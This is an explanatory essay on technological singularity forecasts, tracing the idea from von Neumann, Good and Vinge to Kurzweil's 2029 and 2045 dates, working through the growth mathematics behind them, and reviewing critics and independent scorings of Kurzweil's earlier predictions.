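# Singularity forecasts, accelerating technological change and the danger of transition periods

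## The two claims and where they come from

The technological singularity is a predicted break in history, after which technology changes too fast or too strangely for people to foresee or follow. Forecasters usually date it by extending a trend in which technological change keeps accelerating. A second claim, from politics and history, is that a society is in most danger while it moves from one order to another, because its old institutions have stopped working and the new ones do not work yet. Together, the two claims suggest that people living in the run-up to the singularity and just after it face more danger than anyone before or since.

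The combined argument has five steps:

1. Technology accelerates.
2. The acceleration continues until it reaches a break, at a date that people can estimate.
3. Institutions adjust more slowly than technology changes.
4. Danger is greatest in the gap between the change and the adjustment.
5. Danger falls once new institutions work.

Each step can be false even if the others are true. Technology may have sped up for two centuries but be about to level off. Institutions can lag badly behind a technology that advances steadily, or behind one that arrives once and then hardly changes. A gap may do little harm if the old rules happen to cover the new case. The order that follows a transition may be no safer than the transition itself, for instance because weapons invented along the way remain. The full argument is also much less certain than its individual steps. Someone who gives each of the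 five steps an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier steps are true, should give all five together a chance of about 33 percent.

### Four writers

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped develop the computer and the hydrogen bomb, raised an early version of the worry. Von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, observed that faster machinery had mostly made human undertakings larger rather than shorter, since human reactions and habits fix most time scales. For about 150 years the industrial powers had absorbed the strain by spreading over more territory and joining into bigger political units. By the middle of the twentieth century they had no room left to expand, and von Neumann called the globe "undersized and underorganized" for its technology. He feared that a minor nuclear invention could decide a war before the other side had time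 to devise a countermeasure.

Von Neumann therefore concluded that new political forms would be necessary, and he asked whether people could adjust fast enough. His most hopeful answer was that the species had come through similar tests before, with varying amounts of trouble. The essay thus already links acceleration, slow institutions and danger. He gave no date for a break (1980 appears only as the end of the forecast period) and did not promise safety afterwards, writing that nobody could say when or how the crisis would end.

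The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir written by a friend after von Neumann's death. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and daily life were changing ever faster, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers often quote this as von Neumann's own statement, but it is Ulam's one-sentence summary of the conversation and does not make clear which of the two men chose the word. In a less quoted passage, the memoir reports that after the Second World War von Neumann wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate.

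Neither man proposed a mechanism for the break, but the statistician I. J. Good did in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper that most later writers date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He opened the paper by asserting that human survival depended on building one early.

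Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made Good's machine central to the idea of the singularity and predicted when it would arrive. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, predicted that the technical means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. Vinge said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based the estimate largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He allowed for several routes: an intelligent computer, a network that became intelligent together with its users, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human brain. If he was wrong, he wrote, hardware progress would flatten in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate increasingly complex design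 work, and people would enjoy a golden age of powerful machines that was also an end of progress.

Vinge did not expect the danger to fall afterwards. He wrote that the post-human era could be "pretty bad" and that human extinction was one possibility. He also doubted that any law could stop the singularity from coming, because each advance in automation gives its owner a competitive advantage and a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first.

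The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the subject to a wide public through three books, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), which share a thesis he calls the law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001) explained in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because people or nature use the methods from one stage to create the next. From trends in computing he derived the two dates that now circulate most widely, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, and he kept to both in 2024. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the coming period as neither utopian nor dystopian, and conceded that it would also increase the human capacity for destruction. He discussed the slowness of social institutions, which von Neumann had considered central to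 the danger, as one of the criticisms to answer, under the heading of government regulation.

Von Neumann contributed most of the political half of the five-step argument, and Vinge and Kurzweil contributed the forecast that includes a date. The expectation of safety after the transition comes mainly from later writers on existential risk.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

These writers used "singularity" for more than one event. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted these uses into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

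The singularity in the first sense is the continued acceleration of technological change. The core claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim adds that this change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Yudkowsky associated Kurzweil with this sense of the term.

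"Singularity" can also mean a limit to prediction, sometimes called an event horizon after the boundary of a black hole, from which no light returns. On this view, minds better than human ones will make a future that differs in kind from the past. The strong version holds that nobody can predict that future at all, because predicting a chess computer's moves would require playing as well as the computer does. Vinge used the word in this sense, but he also insisted that superhuman intelligence was essential to it, and thought that von Neumann had still had ordinary progress in mind.

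The remaining sense is Good's intelligence explosion. Once technology can improve the intelligence that produces technology, a feedback loop starts. In the strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as fissions do in a critical mass of uranium, and progress eventually runs at the speed of transistors rather than neurons.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. This forecast contradicts the claim that nobody can predict what such an AI will do. It also contradicts the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion, since progress would then have departed from the old curve long before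 2099.

The conflict also affects the five-step argument. Dating the break requires the acceleration school's smooth curves, while the claim that institutions will be caught unprepared is most persuasive if the future is hard to foresee. But someone who believes nothing can be known about the world after the break has no grounds for saying it will be safe. Anyone who accepts all five steps can therefore hold only a moderate version of the claim that prediction is limited.

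The ambiguity has mattered more since several heads of AI companies announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun. In May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in its "foothills", as Shivam recounts in *AI singularity explained*, and in July Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both declared that it was here. In October, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said much the same at the International Monetary Fund's meeting. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) explained that he thought so because AI had begun to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, took the industry's leaders to mean a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up.

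That standard is much easier to meet than Good's, which requires a machine that far exceeds every person at everything intellectual. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that the executives had not defined their term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he went through several older definitions and concluded that the world met none of them. For example, people could still switch the systems off and had not merged with them. Clark and Marcus disagree about how far AI has come, but they also disagree about what "singularity" means, and the same facts can satisfy Kahn's description and fall short of Good's.

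### Three kinds of growth

"Exponential" has an exact meaning, though people often use it loosely to mean "very fast". Two related kinds of growth are faster. Let W be the growing quantity, t the time and k a constant.

In exponential growth, a quantity grows in proportion to its size, dW/dt = kW, so its doubling time is constant at (ln 2)/k years. The curve has no special point, because any stretch looks like any other of the same length when the vertical axis is rescaled.

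In double-exponential growth, the growth rate k grows exponentially. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, but the quantity is still finite at every date.

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date. It arises when the growth rate rises with the quantity. The simplest case is dW/dt = kW², whose solution, W = 1/(k(T − t)), grows without limit as t approaches T. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into a finite time, just as 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … never passes 20.

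All three quantities in the table start at the same size and first double after ten years. In the double-exponential case, the growth rate doubles every ten years.

| Growth | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | 100 years |
| Double-exponential | 10 years | 5.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.4 years | 34.6 years |
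| Hyperbolic | 10 years | 5 years | 2.5 years | 0.6 years | 1 week | just under 20 years |

The curves are hard to tell apart until late. After 15 years the three quantities are about 2.8, 3.6 and 4 times their starting size, and poor historical data could easily hide those differences. After 20 years the first two are 4 and 8 times their starting size, and the third is infinite.

Only hyperbolic growth contains a mathematical singularity, and Kurzweil does not claim that technology follows it. He wrote that growth rates stay finite and that the break exists from the standpoint of people whose minds have not been enhanced. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, works through the hyperbolic case and sets it aside because finite matter and energy can hardly yield infinite knowledge and because the trends so far fit a double exponential. His evidence in 2001 was that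 computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. These shrinking doubling times count against a plain exponential, but they do not by themselves show whether growth is double exponential or hyperbolic.

A forecaster who fits a hyperbola gets the date T from the curve itself. With either of the other curves, the forecaster must pick a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and argue that something decisive happens when the curve crosses it, so a date like 2045 is no more reliable than the choice of threshold.

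### Two strengths of the transition claim

The political claim that transitions are dangerous has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a society moving from one order to another faces more risk than it would have by staying in the old one. In the strong form, the transition is more dangerous than the settled orders before and after it.

The weak form can be true even if the strong form is false. A society's yearly chance of catastrophe might be 1 percent under the old order, 3 percent during the change and 5 percent under the new one. The change would then raise the risk, but the new order would be riskier still. Vinge's picture of the post-human era allows for this possibility.

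The weak and strong forms need different evidence. To test the weak form, a researcher can compare societies in transition with similar societies that are not, while checking that the danger didn't come from the crisis that set off the transition. The strong form also requires a record of what came afterwards, long enough to show whether the risk fell. Such records exist for past revolutions and economic upheavals but cannot yet exist for a singularity, so there the strong form has to rest on analogy or theory. The two forms also lead to different practical advice, because hurrying through a dangerous transition makes sense only if the risk is lower afterwards.

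Calling a period "most dangerous" also requires saying whether the risk is measured per year or over the whole period. A ten-year transition with a 3 percent yearly risk of catastrophe is three times as dangerous per year as a settled century with a 1 percent yearly risk. But its total risk is less than half as large, at about 26 percent compared with about 63 percent.

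## How Kurzweil derives 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil starts from a general law about technology, fits a growth curve to the price of computing, and finds the dates when that curve passes estimates of what human brains can do. He needs these estimates because the curve is finite at every date, so it cannot give a date for the singularity on its own.

### One S-curve after another

According to Kurzweil, any single technology follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears its limits. Engineers then turn to a different approach, which follows its own S-curve, starting from about where the old one flattened. Kurzweil calls each approach a paradigm, and argues that performance keeps improving exponentially across successive paradigms even though each one levels off.

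In Kurzweil's scheme, two feedback loops drive the chain. The first produces exponential growth because engineers use the products of one stage to build the next, as when they design new chips on existing computers. The second makes the growth rate itself rise because success attracts money. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in revenue by 2005.

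The standard objection is that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it does for rabbits that reach a new continent. Kurzweil replies that technology draws on resources that growth does not use up, namely the expanding stock of tools and the variety of human ingenuity and market conditions. He accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computing, but puts that limit a couple of centuries away.

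The weak point in the argument is the handover from one S-curve to the next. A flattening S-curve does not create its successor, and Kurzweil expects one because handovers have happened at least four times in computing. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, describes the law as a trend that Kurzweil takes to prove the singularity inevitable. Four handovers in one industry are decent evidence for a fifth, but much weaker evidence for the long run of further handovers that a forecast for 2045 may need.

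### The price of computing and other curves

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of the computing speed that $1,000, adjusted for inflation, bought with each of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The machines span five types of hardware: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, telephone relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the last type. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

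He has kept extending the chart. In remarks collected on a web page titled *Ray Kurzweil*, he puts the gain since a German machine of 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold and says war and peace did not affect the trend. That is about 56 doublings in 85 years, or one every 18 months on average. This trend is the strongest part of his case because it continued after several technologies reached their limits.

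He also offers curves for computer memory, magnetic storage, wireless communication, the number of Internet hosts, device size and DNA sequencing. The DNA example shows how the method can be more accurate than expert intuition. In 1990, biologists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many thought that finishing would take a century. If output doubled every year from then on, the job would take a little over 13 years, and the fifteen-year project did finish slightly early.

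### The milestone chart

Another Kurzweil chart, "Countdown to Singularity", goes back to the origin of life. It plots how long ago each major event happened against the time until the next one, with both axes logarithmic. Complex cells appeared two billion years after the first life, while the World Wide Web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer. The points lie close to a straight line.

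A chart like this can show a straight line because people remember more events from recent times. Suppose a chronicler lists events from a million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gap between each event and the next is nine-tenths of the earlier event's age, so the points form a perfect line. A chronicler in 1500 with the same habit would have drawn the same line, ending in 1500.

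Kurzweil answers the charge of selection by saying that he combined fifteen lists, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration. The physicist Theodore Modis merged similar events from such lists into 28 "canonical milestones" and got the same result. Merging lists evens out disagreements over dates, but it cannot remove a bias shared by all the compilers, who lived within a few decades of one another.

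Modis himself became a sharp critic of Kurzweil. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) accused believers in the singularity of neglecting to define terms precisely, check data carefully and estimate uncertainty. He acknowledged that a BBC science programme had found his own papers on the subject "too speculative". He argued that if the milestones really followed an exponential pattern, 2025 alone would bring more of them than the whole twentieth century, and that such events were already overdue in 2012. If they followed an S-curve instead, change would be near its fastest and about to slow, and the baby boomers would see more of it than any generation before or after.

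How overdue the milestones are depends heavily on the curve. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) fitted a hyperbola to the same canonical milestones and got a rate of 2.054/(2029 − t) milestones per year, where t is the calendar year. Each gap lasts about half the time left until 2029. A similar list of biological transitions gave 2027. The hyperbola implies about three milestones in the twentieth century, one between 2000 and 2012, and only 0.6 in 2025. On this curve, little was overdue when Modis wrote, but four or five events as important as agriculture or the printing press should have occurred between 2000 and the start of 2026.

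The fit also conflicts with Kurzweil's claim that technology grows double-exponentially, because a line of this slope on his milestone chart indicates hyperbolic growth, which he rejects. Bellina and colleagues explain the hyperbola with a model in which new things come from combining existing ones, an idea close to Kurzweil's own first feedback loop. They warn against taking the end date literally, because growth becomes infinite only if the model uses continuous time and events. If events occur one by one, as they do in reality, growth in the same model is explosive but finite.

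### The growth equation

Kurzweil develops his mathematics in stages in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. Let A be the stock of knowledge about building computers. If computing power is proportional to A, and new knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, then dA/dt = kA and A grows exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises and A grows double-exponentially. But this version assumes rising budgets, and spending on computers cannot outgrow the economy forever.

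Another version does without the budgets:

dA/dt = kA log A

The growth rate is now k log A, so it rises slowly as knowledge accumulates. Kurzweil justifies the logarithm with a network effect. He argues that in a network of n users, the value to each user grows like log n, because doubling the Internet makes it more useful to any one person but not twice as useful. The value of the whole network is then proportional to n log n.

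To see why A never becomes infinite, work out how long it takes to grow from A₀ to some higher level. With natural logarithms, the time is

(1/k) × (log log A − log log A₀).

The double logarithm grows extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so A would take infinitely long to become infinite. The solution is A = A₀ raised to the power e^(kt). A is squared every (log 2)/k years, so 10 becomes 100, then 10,000, then 100 million.

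Slightly stronger feedback makes the curve reach infinity at a finite date. Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that this happens whenever growth is proportional to A raised to a power above 1. With k = 1 and a starting value of 1, a power of 1.01 produces infinity after 100 units of time. Kurzweil's logarithmic form avoids this outcome, which he thought implausible in a finite world.

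The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord arrived at the same equation before finding that Kurzweil had proposed it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives it a plausible interpretation: A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another. Ord also points out that double-exponential growth requires a narrow set of conditions. If researchers duplicate one another's work, or if new ideas get harder to find, growth can easily become slower than double-exponential. Kurzweil's objection to infinity is therefore a good reason to doubt that Moravec's powers describe the long run, but it does little to show that growth will follow exactly A log A in the meantime.

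For his forecasts Kurzweil used a curve that he fitted to the twentieth-century machines. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y, then

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11.

The doubling time on this curve is 2.8 years in 1930, 2.0 years in 1958 and 1.2 years in 2000, close to the doubling times he quotes. The growth rate itself doubles every 57 years, so the second level of acceleration is gentle.

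### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted claim about the pace of change is that the twenty-first century will produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His only assumption is that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so after ten decades it is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times what it was.

The total depends on how one adds up the decades. Kurzweil's figures match a sum that applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly through each decade, the total is 10 × 1,023/log 2, or about 14,760 years. Using the final rate also reproduces his claim that a century of progress fits into the next 25 years. *Ray Kurzweil*, the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk he gave, gives a figure of 10,000 years of progress for the next 90 years, which the same method reproduces.

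| Period | Kurzweil's figure | Each decade at its closing rate | Rate rising smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th century | 20 to 25 years | 20 years | 14 years |
| Next 25 years | 100 years | 100 years | 67 years |
| Next 90 years | 10,000 years | 10,220 years | 7,370 years |
| Next 100 years | 20,000 years | 20,460 years | 14,760 years |

The shortcut inflates the total by about 40 percent, which matters little for a claim about orders of magnitude. Kurzweil also says that the acceleration is accelerating, which would raise the total again. The assumed ten-year doubling time matters far more. If the rate doubled every twenty years, a smooth rise would give only about 890 years of progress.

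Kurzweil also wrote that the world would repeat the twentieth century's twenty years of progress in fourteen years, and then again in seven. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, takes the sequence literally and finds that it soon becomes absurd. If each step took half as long as the one before, the steps would total 28 years and progress would become infinite in 2028. Kurzweil's assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade doesn't lead to this result, because successive blocks of twenty years' progress would take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, and their total would keep growing without limit.

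The more serious problem is how to measure progress. *How Much Progress?*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), calculates that the claim implies growth of 7 percent a year. It concludes that if "progress" means human knowledge, understanding or well-being, Kurzweil must be "wildly wrong". At that growth rate, the entire nineteenth century, with its railways, telegraphs and germ theory, would amount to about five days of progress at the rate of 2000. Kurzweil could answer that the doubling time used to be longer, but he would then need a measure of progress that shows this, and the closest he has is the milestone chart.

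### From brains to dates

Kurzweil estimates how many calculations per second a human brain performs in order to turn the price of computing into a date for human-level AI. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶ for a machine that reproduces what each brain region does, and 10¹⁹ for one that simulates every neuron and connection in detail.

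Kurzweil expected supercomputers to pass the lower figure around 2010 and a $1,000 machine to do so around 2020, or around 2023 on the fitted curve. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, with effective models of all its regions by the mid-2020s. Allowing a few years to combine the hardware and software, he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge converses in writing with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

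The date 2045 needs a further calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs from the book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world spends about $10¹² a year on computing, enough for 10⁹ purchases of $1,000. Each year's new machines therefore perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each also perform 10²⁶, so each year's new hardware matches the whole of humanity.
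4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶, and a year's new hardware performs 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains.

Kurzweil decided that the billionfold excess over humanity would count as the singularity, because the first match would not yet be a deep enough change. Kurzweil (2005) therefore says in *A singularity q + a* that he "set" the date as 2045.

The arithmetic is correct, but the dates do not match his own curve. The table compares them, assuming constant spending of $1 trillion a year where the calculation depends on spending.

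| Calculations per second for $1,000 | What the level stands for | Year on the fitted curve | Date in Kurzweil's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | One brain, by function | 2023 | About 2020 to 2023 |
| 10¹⁷ | A year's new hardware equals all human brains | 2026 | Early 2030s |
| 10¹⁹ | One brain, simulated in detail | 2032 | None given |
| 10²⁶ | A year's new hardware equals a billion times all human brains | 2049 | Mid-2040s |

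On the curve, a trillion dollars in 2045 buys about 24 million times the capacity of all human brains, well short of a billion times. An error of four years in either direction is small for a forecast made forty years ahead. Kurzweil is also right that errors in estimating the brain's capacity hardly affect the result. If the estimate were a thousand times higher, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain less than nine years later.

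But the choice of threshold changes the predicted date of the singularity by more than twenty years, and the data don't show which threshold is right. AI Impacts asks why computing capacity a billion times humanity's should transform the world when capacity equal to humanity's would not. It suggests that the billionfold figure makes more sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened. The calculation also counts only one year's new hardware, when it should compare all the hardware in use with all living brains. The difference is minor if computers last only a few years.

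The description of 2045 has changed while the date has stayed the same. In an interview excerpted in The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, Kurzweil defines the singularity as the time when people multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI. Penguin, which published *The Singularity Is Nearer* in Britain, describes a millionfold gain by the same year. That thousandfold difference corresponds to about seven years on the fitted curve.

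### Ceilings and knees

Modis's main argument is that growth that looks exponential is always the early part of an S-curve. S-curves are usually modeled with the logistic function, whose growth rate is proportional both to the current quantity and to how far that quantity is below its ceiling. With a ceiling M, a midpoint t₀ and a steepness a, the quantity at time t is M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))). Long before the midpoint, this is nearly exponential.

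Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves and eventually level off. Modis answers that these successive S-curves form a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Kurzweil agrees, but he puts the limit higher than Modis does and expects the larger curve to level off only after the singularity.

Modis tries to estimate how much a trend can still grow once it has become important. An exponential runs 15 percent above the matching logistic when growth has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, and he takes this as the point where nobody could still confuse the two. He then looks for when each of several trends began to seriously affect society. For US oil he picks the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses and cumulative production stood at 7 percent of its eventual ceiling. His figures for world population and Moore's law are 8 percent and about 12 percent. He concludes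 that a trend that has just become important has only a 7- to 14-fold increase left, far too little for a singularity.

This estimate is not very reliable. Modis chose the moments of serious impact himself, and two of his three cases are an oilfield resource and a population, which have obvious physical limits. Early data also provide very little information about a distant ceiling, because at 1 percent of the ceiling, a logistic and an exponential differ by only 1 percent. His forecasts from logistic fits have also had problems. He expected Internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off for a while at 33 percent of the population around the early 2020s, but by 2024 about two-thirds of all people in the world were online.

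His objection to the "knee of the curve", the point at which Kurzweil says an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon explosive, is stronger. An exponential has no such point. If a quantity doubles every year, its curve on a ten-year chart stays in the bottom eighth until three years before the right-hand edge. On a twenty-year chart, the curve also stays in the bottom eighth until three years before the edge, which is now ten years later. The position of the bend depends on the chart's scale, and on a logarithmic scale there is no bend.

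Kurzweil's definition gives him a partial defence, since people may well notice a trend only when it reaches a size that matters to them. In his parable, lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1 percent of a lake when the owner leaves on holiday. Seven doublings later, they have covered the whole lake and killed the fish. The size of the lake determines when the owner should worry, but it also stops the lily pads from growing further, so the parable describes an S-curve.

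In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) used Kurzweil's picture of successive S-curves and reached the opposite conclusion to his. They fitted a sum of several logistic curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023, and checked the result against counts of research papers. In their fit, the current wave, based on deep learning, grows fastest around 2024 and fades around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation starts another wave.

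The disagreement depends entirely on that condition, because Kurzweil's law predicts a fresh innovation. A model that assumes each wave has a ceiling will always forecast that the latest wave ends. The data are also counts of new systems, so a chess program has the same weight as the AI that, as Jack Clark wrote in 2026, had begun to work at the frontier of science. Abilities may have grown faster since 2024 even if the number of new systems peaked that year.

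### Which technologies count

Critics also accuse Kurzweil of picking technologies that fit his argument, and their usual counterexample is transport. Travel became much faster between the horse carriage and the jet, but the speed record for crewed jet aircraft dates from 1976, and Concorde, the fastest airliner to see long service, retired in 2003. Cars have become much safer since the 1950s, but their speed has grown nowhere near exponentially.

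Kurzweil replies by pointing to more than forty graphs from different fields and by limiting the precise version of the law to information technologies. He adds that "everything of importance" will eventually consist essentially of information technology, including medicine and, through molecular manufacturing, physical goods. The limit makes the law more accurate, but his argument then depends on this further prediction, and digitising the plans for a factory or a clinical trial does not by itself speed up either one.

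His graphs also mix different kinds of measure. The price of a calculation can in principle keep falling for a very long time, but the number of Internet users cannot exceed the number of people. US patents are a crude measure of progress, but a broader one, covering aircraft and chemicals as well as chips, and they show no double exponential. Bellina and colleagues found that the number of patents has grown at a plain exponential rate since the late nineteenth century, after a faster start.

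Kurzweil answers the objection that nobody can predict inventions by comparing technology to a gas, whose pressure is predictable even though the path of a single molecule is not. The comparison works best for computing, where many firms pursue the same measurable goal and one firm's failure barely affects overall progress. It works less well for shifts between paradigms, which are few and may each depend on a single discovery.

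### From computing power to intelligence

The largest step in the argument is from hardware to minds. Kurzweil had written that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and that the organisation of the software mattered even more. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), a reaction to the book, nevertheless took him to believe that AI lacked only computing power. He has sometimes encouraged this simpler reading. The NZ Herald describes him showing a chart of computing power per dollar and saying that its diagonal line explained why the singularity was only twenty years away.

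For software, Kurzweil argues separately that the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling every year, and that working models followed soon after the data. By 2005, researchers had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil never measures this progress in a way that yields a date. More data about the brain need not bring a proportional gain in understanding, and he shows no curve for understanding. The omission matters because a thirty-year delay in software would put his forecast off by thirty years, while a thousandfold error about hardware would put it off by only nine.

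Engineers instead built today's leading AI systems by training artificial neural networks on huge quantities of text and other data, without a finished model of the brain. Kurzweil had written in 2001 that computers would learn by reading the world's literature, but he called brain scanning the most compelling path and tied the 2029 date to it. His forecast required only that cheap computing would make some route to human-level AI practical. The success of neural networks supports that weaker claim but not his reasoning for the date, because the brain models he expected to supply the software played little part.

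## How dated forecasts have turned out

Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 are still in the future, but *The Age of Spiritual Machines* also described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail, so readers can check how well his method worked over ten and twenty years. Kurzweil and outside judges have both graded the 2009 forecasts, and he gave them a score at least twice as high as the judges did.

### The scores

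In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in one of his books. He judged 115 entirely correct and 12 "essentially correct", meaning a few years late, which together make 86 percent. He called 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Earlier that year he had found only 108 predictions in the same book and graded 102 of them, or 94 percent, correct or essentially correct.

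Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised the main independent checks. His *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. The volunteers made 531 judgments in total; one rated all 172 statements and another only 10. Of these judgments, 42 percent were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 percent "false" or "weakly false". A separate group from the volunteering site Youtopia judged 171 of the statements more harshly, rating 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false.

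Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 judgments. This time 24 percent were on the true side and 67 percent on the false side. More than half of all judgments were a plain "false", according to the breakdown in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

The programmer Dan Luu objected that people misread these figures, which are shares of votes, as shares of predictions. When Luu averaged the votes on each statement for 2019, only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true" and 32 rounded to "false". But averaging is a severe test, because a statement that three-quarters of the judges call true and the rest call false averages only "weakly true". Luu also complained that the judges had skipped statements as they pleased. That is a serious problem for the 2009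 results but a small one for 2019, when 24 judges marked every statement and supplied more than four-fifths of the votes.

Luu then graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia, with dates from 1985 to 2019, and found that 4 of the 59 clear enough to rate were correct.

| Judge | Target date | Predictions | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
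| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |
| Luu | 1985 to 2019 | 59 | 7% | not used | 93% |

The lower score for 2019 is to be expected if Kurzweil overestimates the speed of change, because the error in a forecast that is too fast grows every year. But the two scores came from different groups of judges, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

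### How wording and lateness change the score

Lateness explains little of the disagreement about Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. The late predictions add only 8 percentage points to his total, and the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil* also allowed him two extra years, until 2011. Most of the disagreement comes from how the judges interpreted his wording. Armstrong told his volunteers to give no benefit of the doubt and to ask what a reader in 1999 would have expected, whereas Kurzweil asked whether the words could fit the world as it turned out.

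He had predicted, for example, that computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small music players as pins. He had also predicted displays that project images directly onto the eye. A few such devices existed, mostly for military use, and he pointed out that he had not said they would be common.

Kurzweil did predict that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly" used, and he defended that prediction too, pointing out that makers of image sensors and some other components stacked their circuits vertically. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* that these were niche products. Market analysts expected them to have only about 6 percent of the semiconductor market outside memory even by 2015.

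Kurzweil's prediction of a translating telephone is the best case for leniency about dates. He conceded that nobody could buy one in June 2009, but phone apps that translated speech were on sale by that December. A strict judge could fairly mark the prediction false, since Kurzweil had expected people to use such phones commonly, and the early apps were poor. Yet the technology did arrive, so planning for it in 1999 would have been reasonable, though early.

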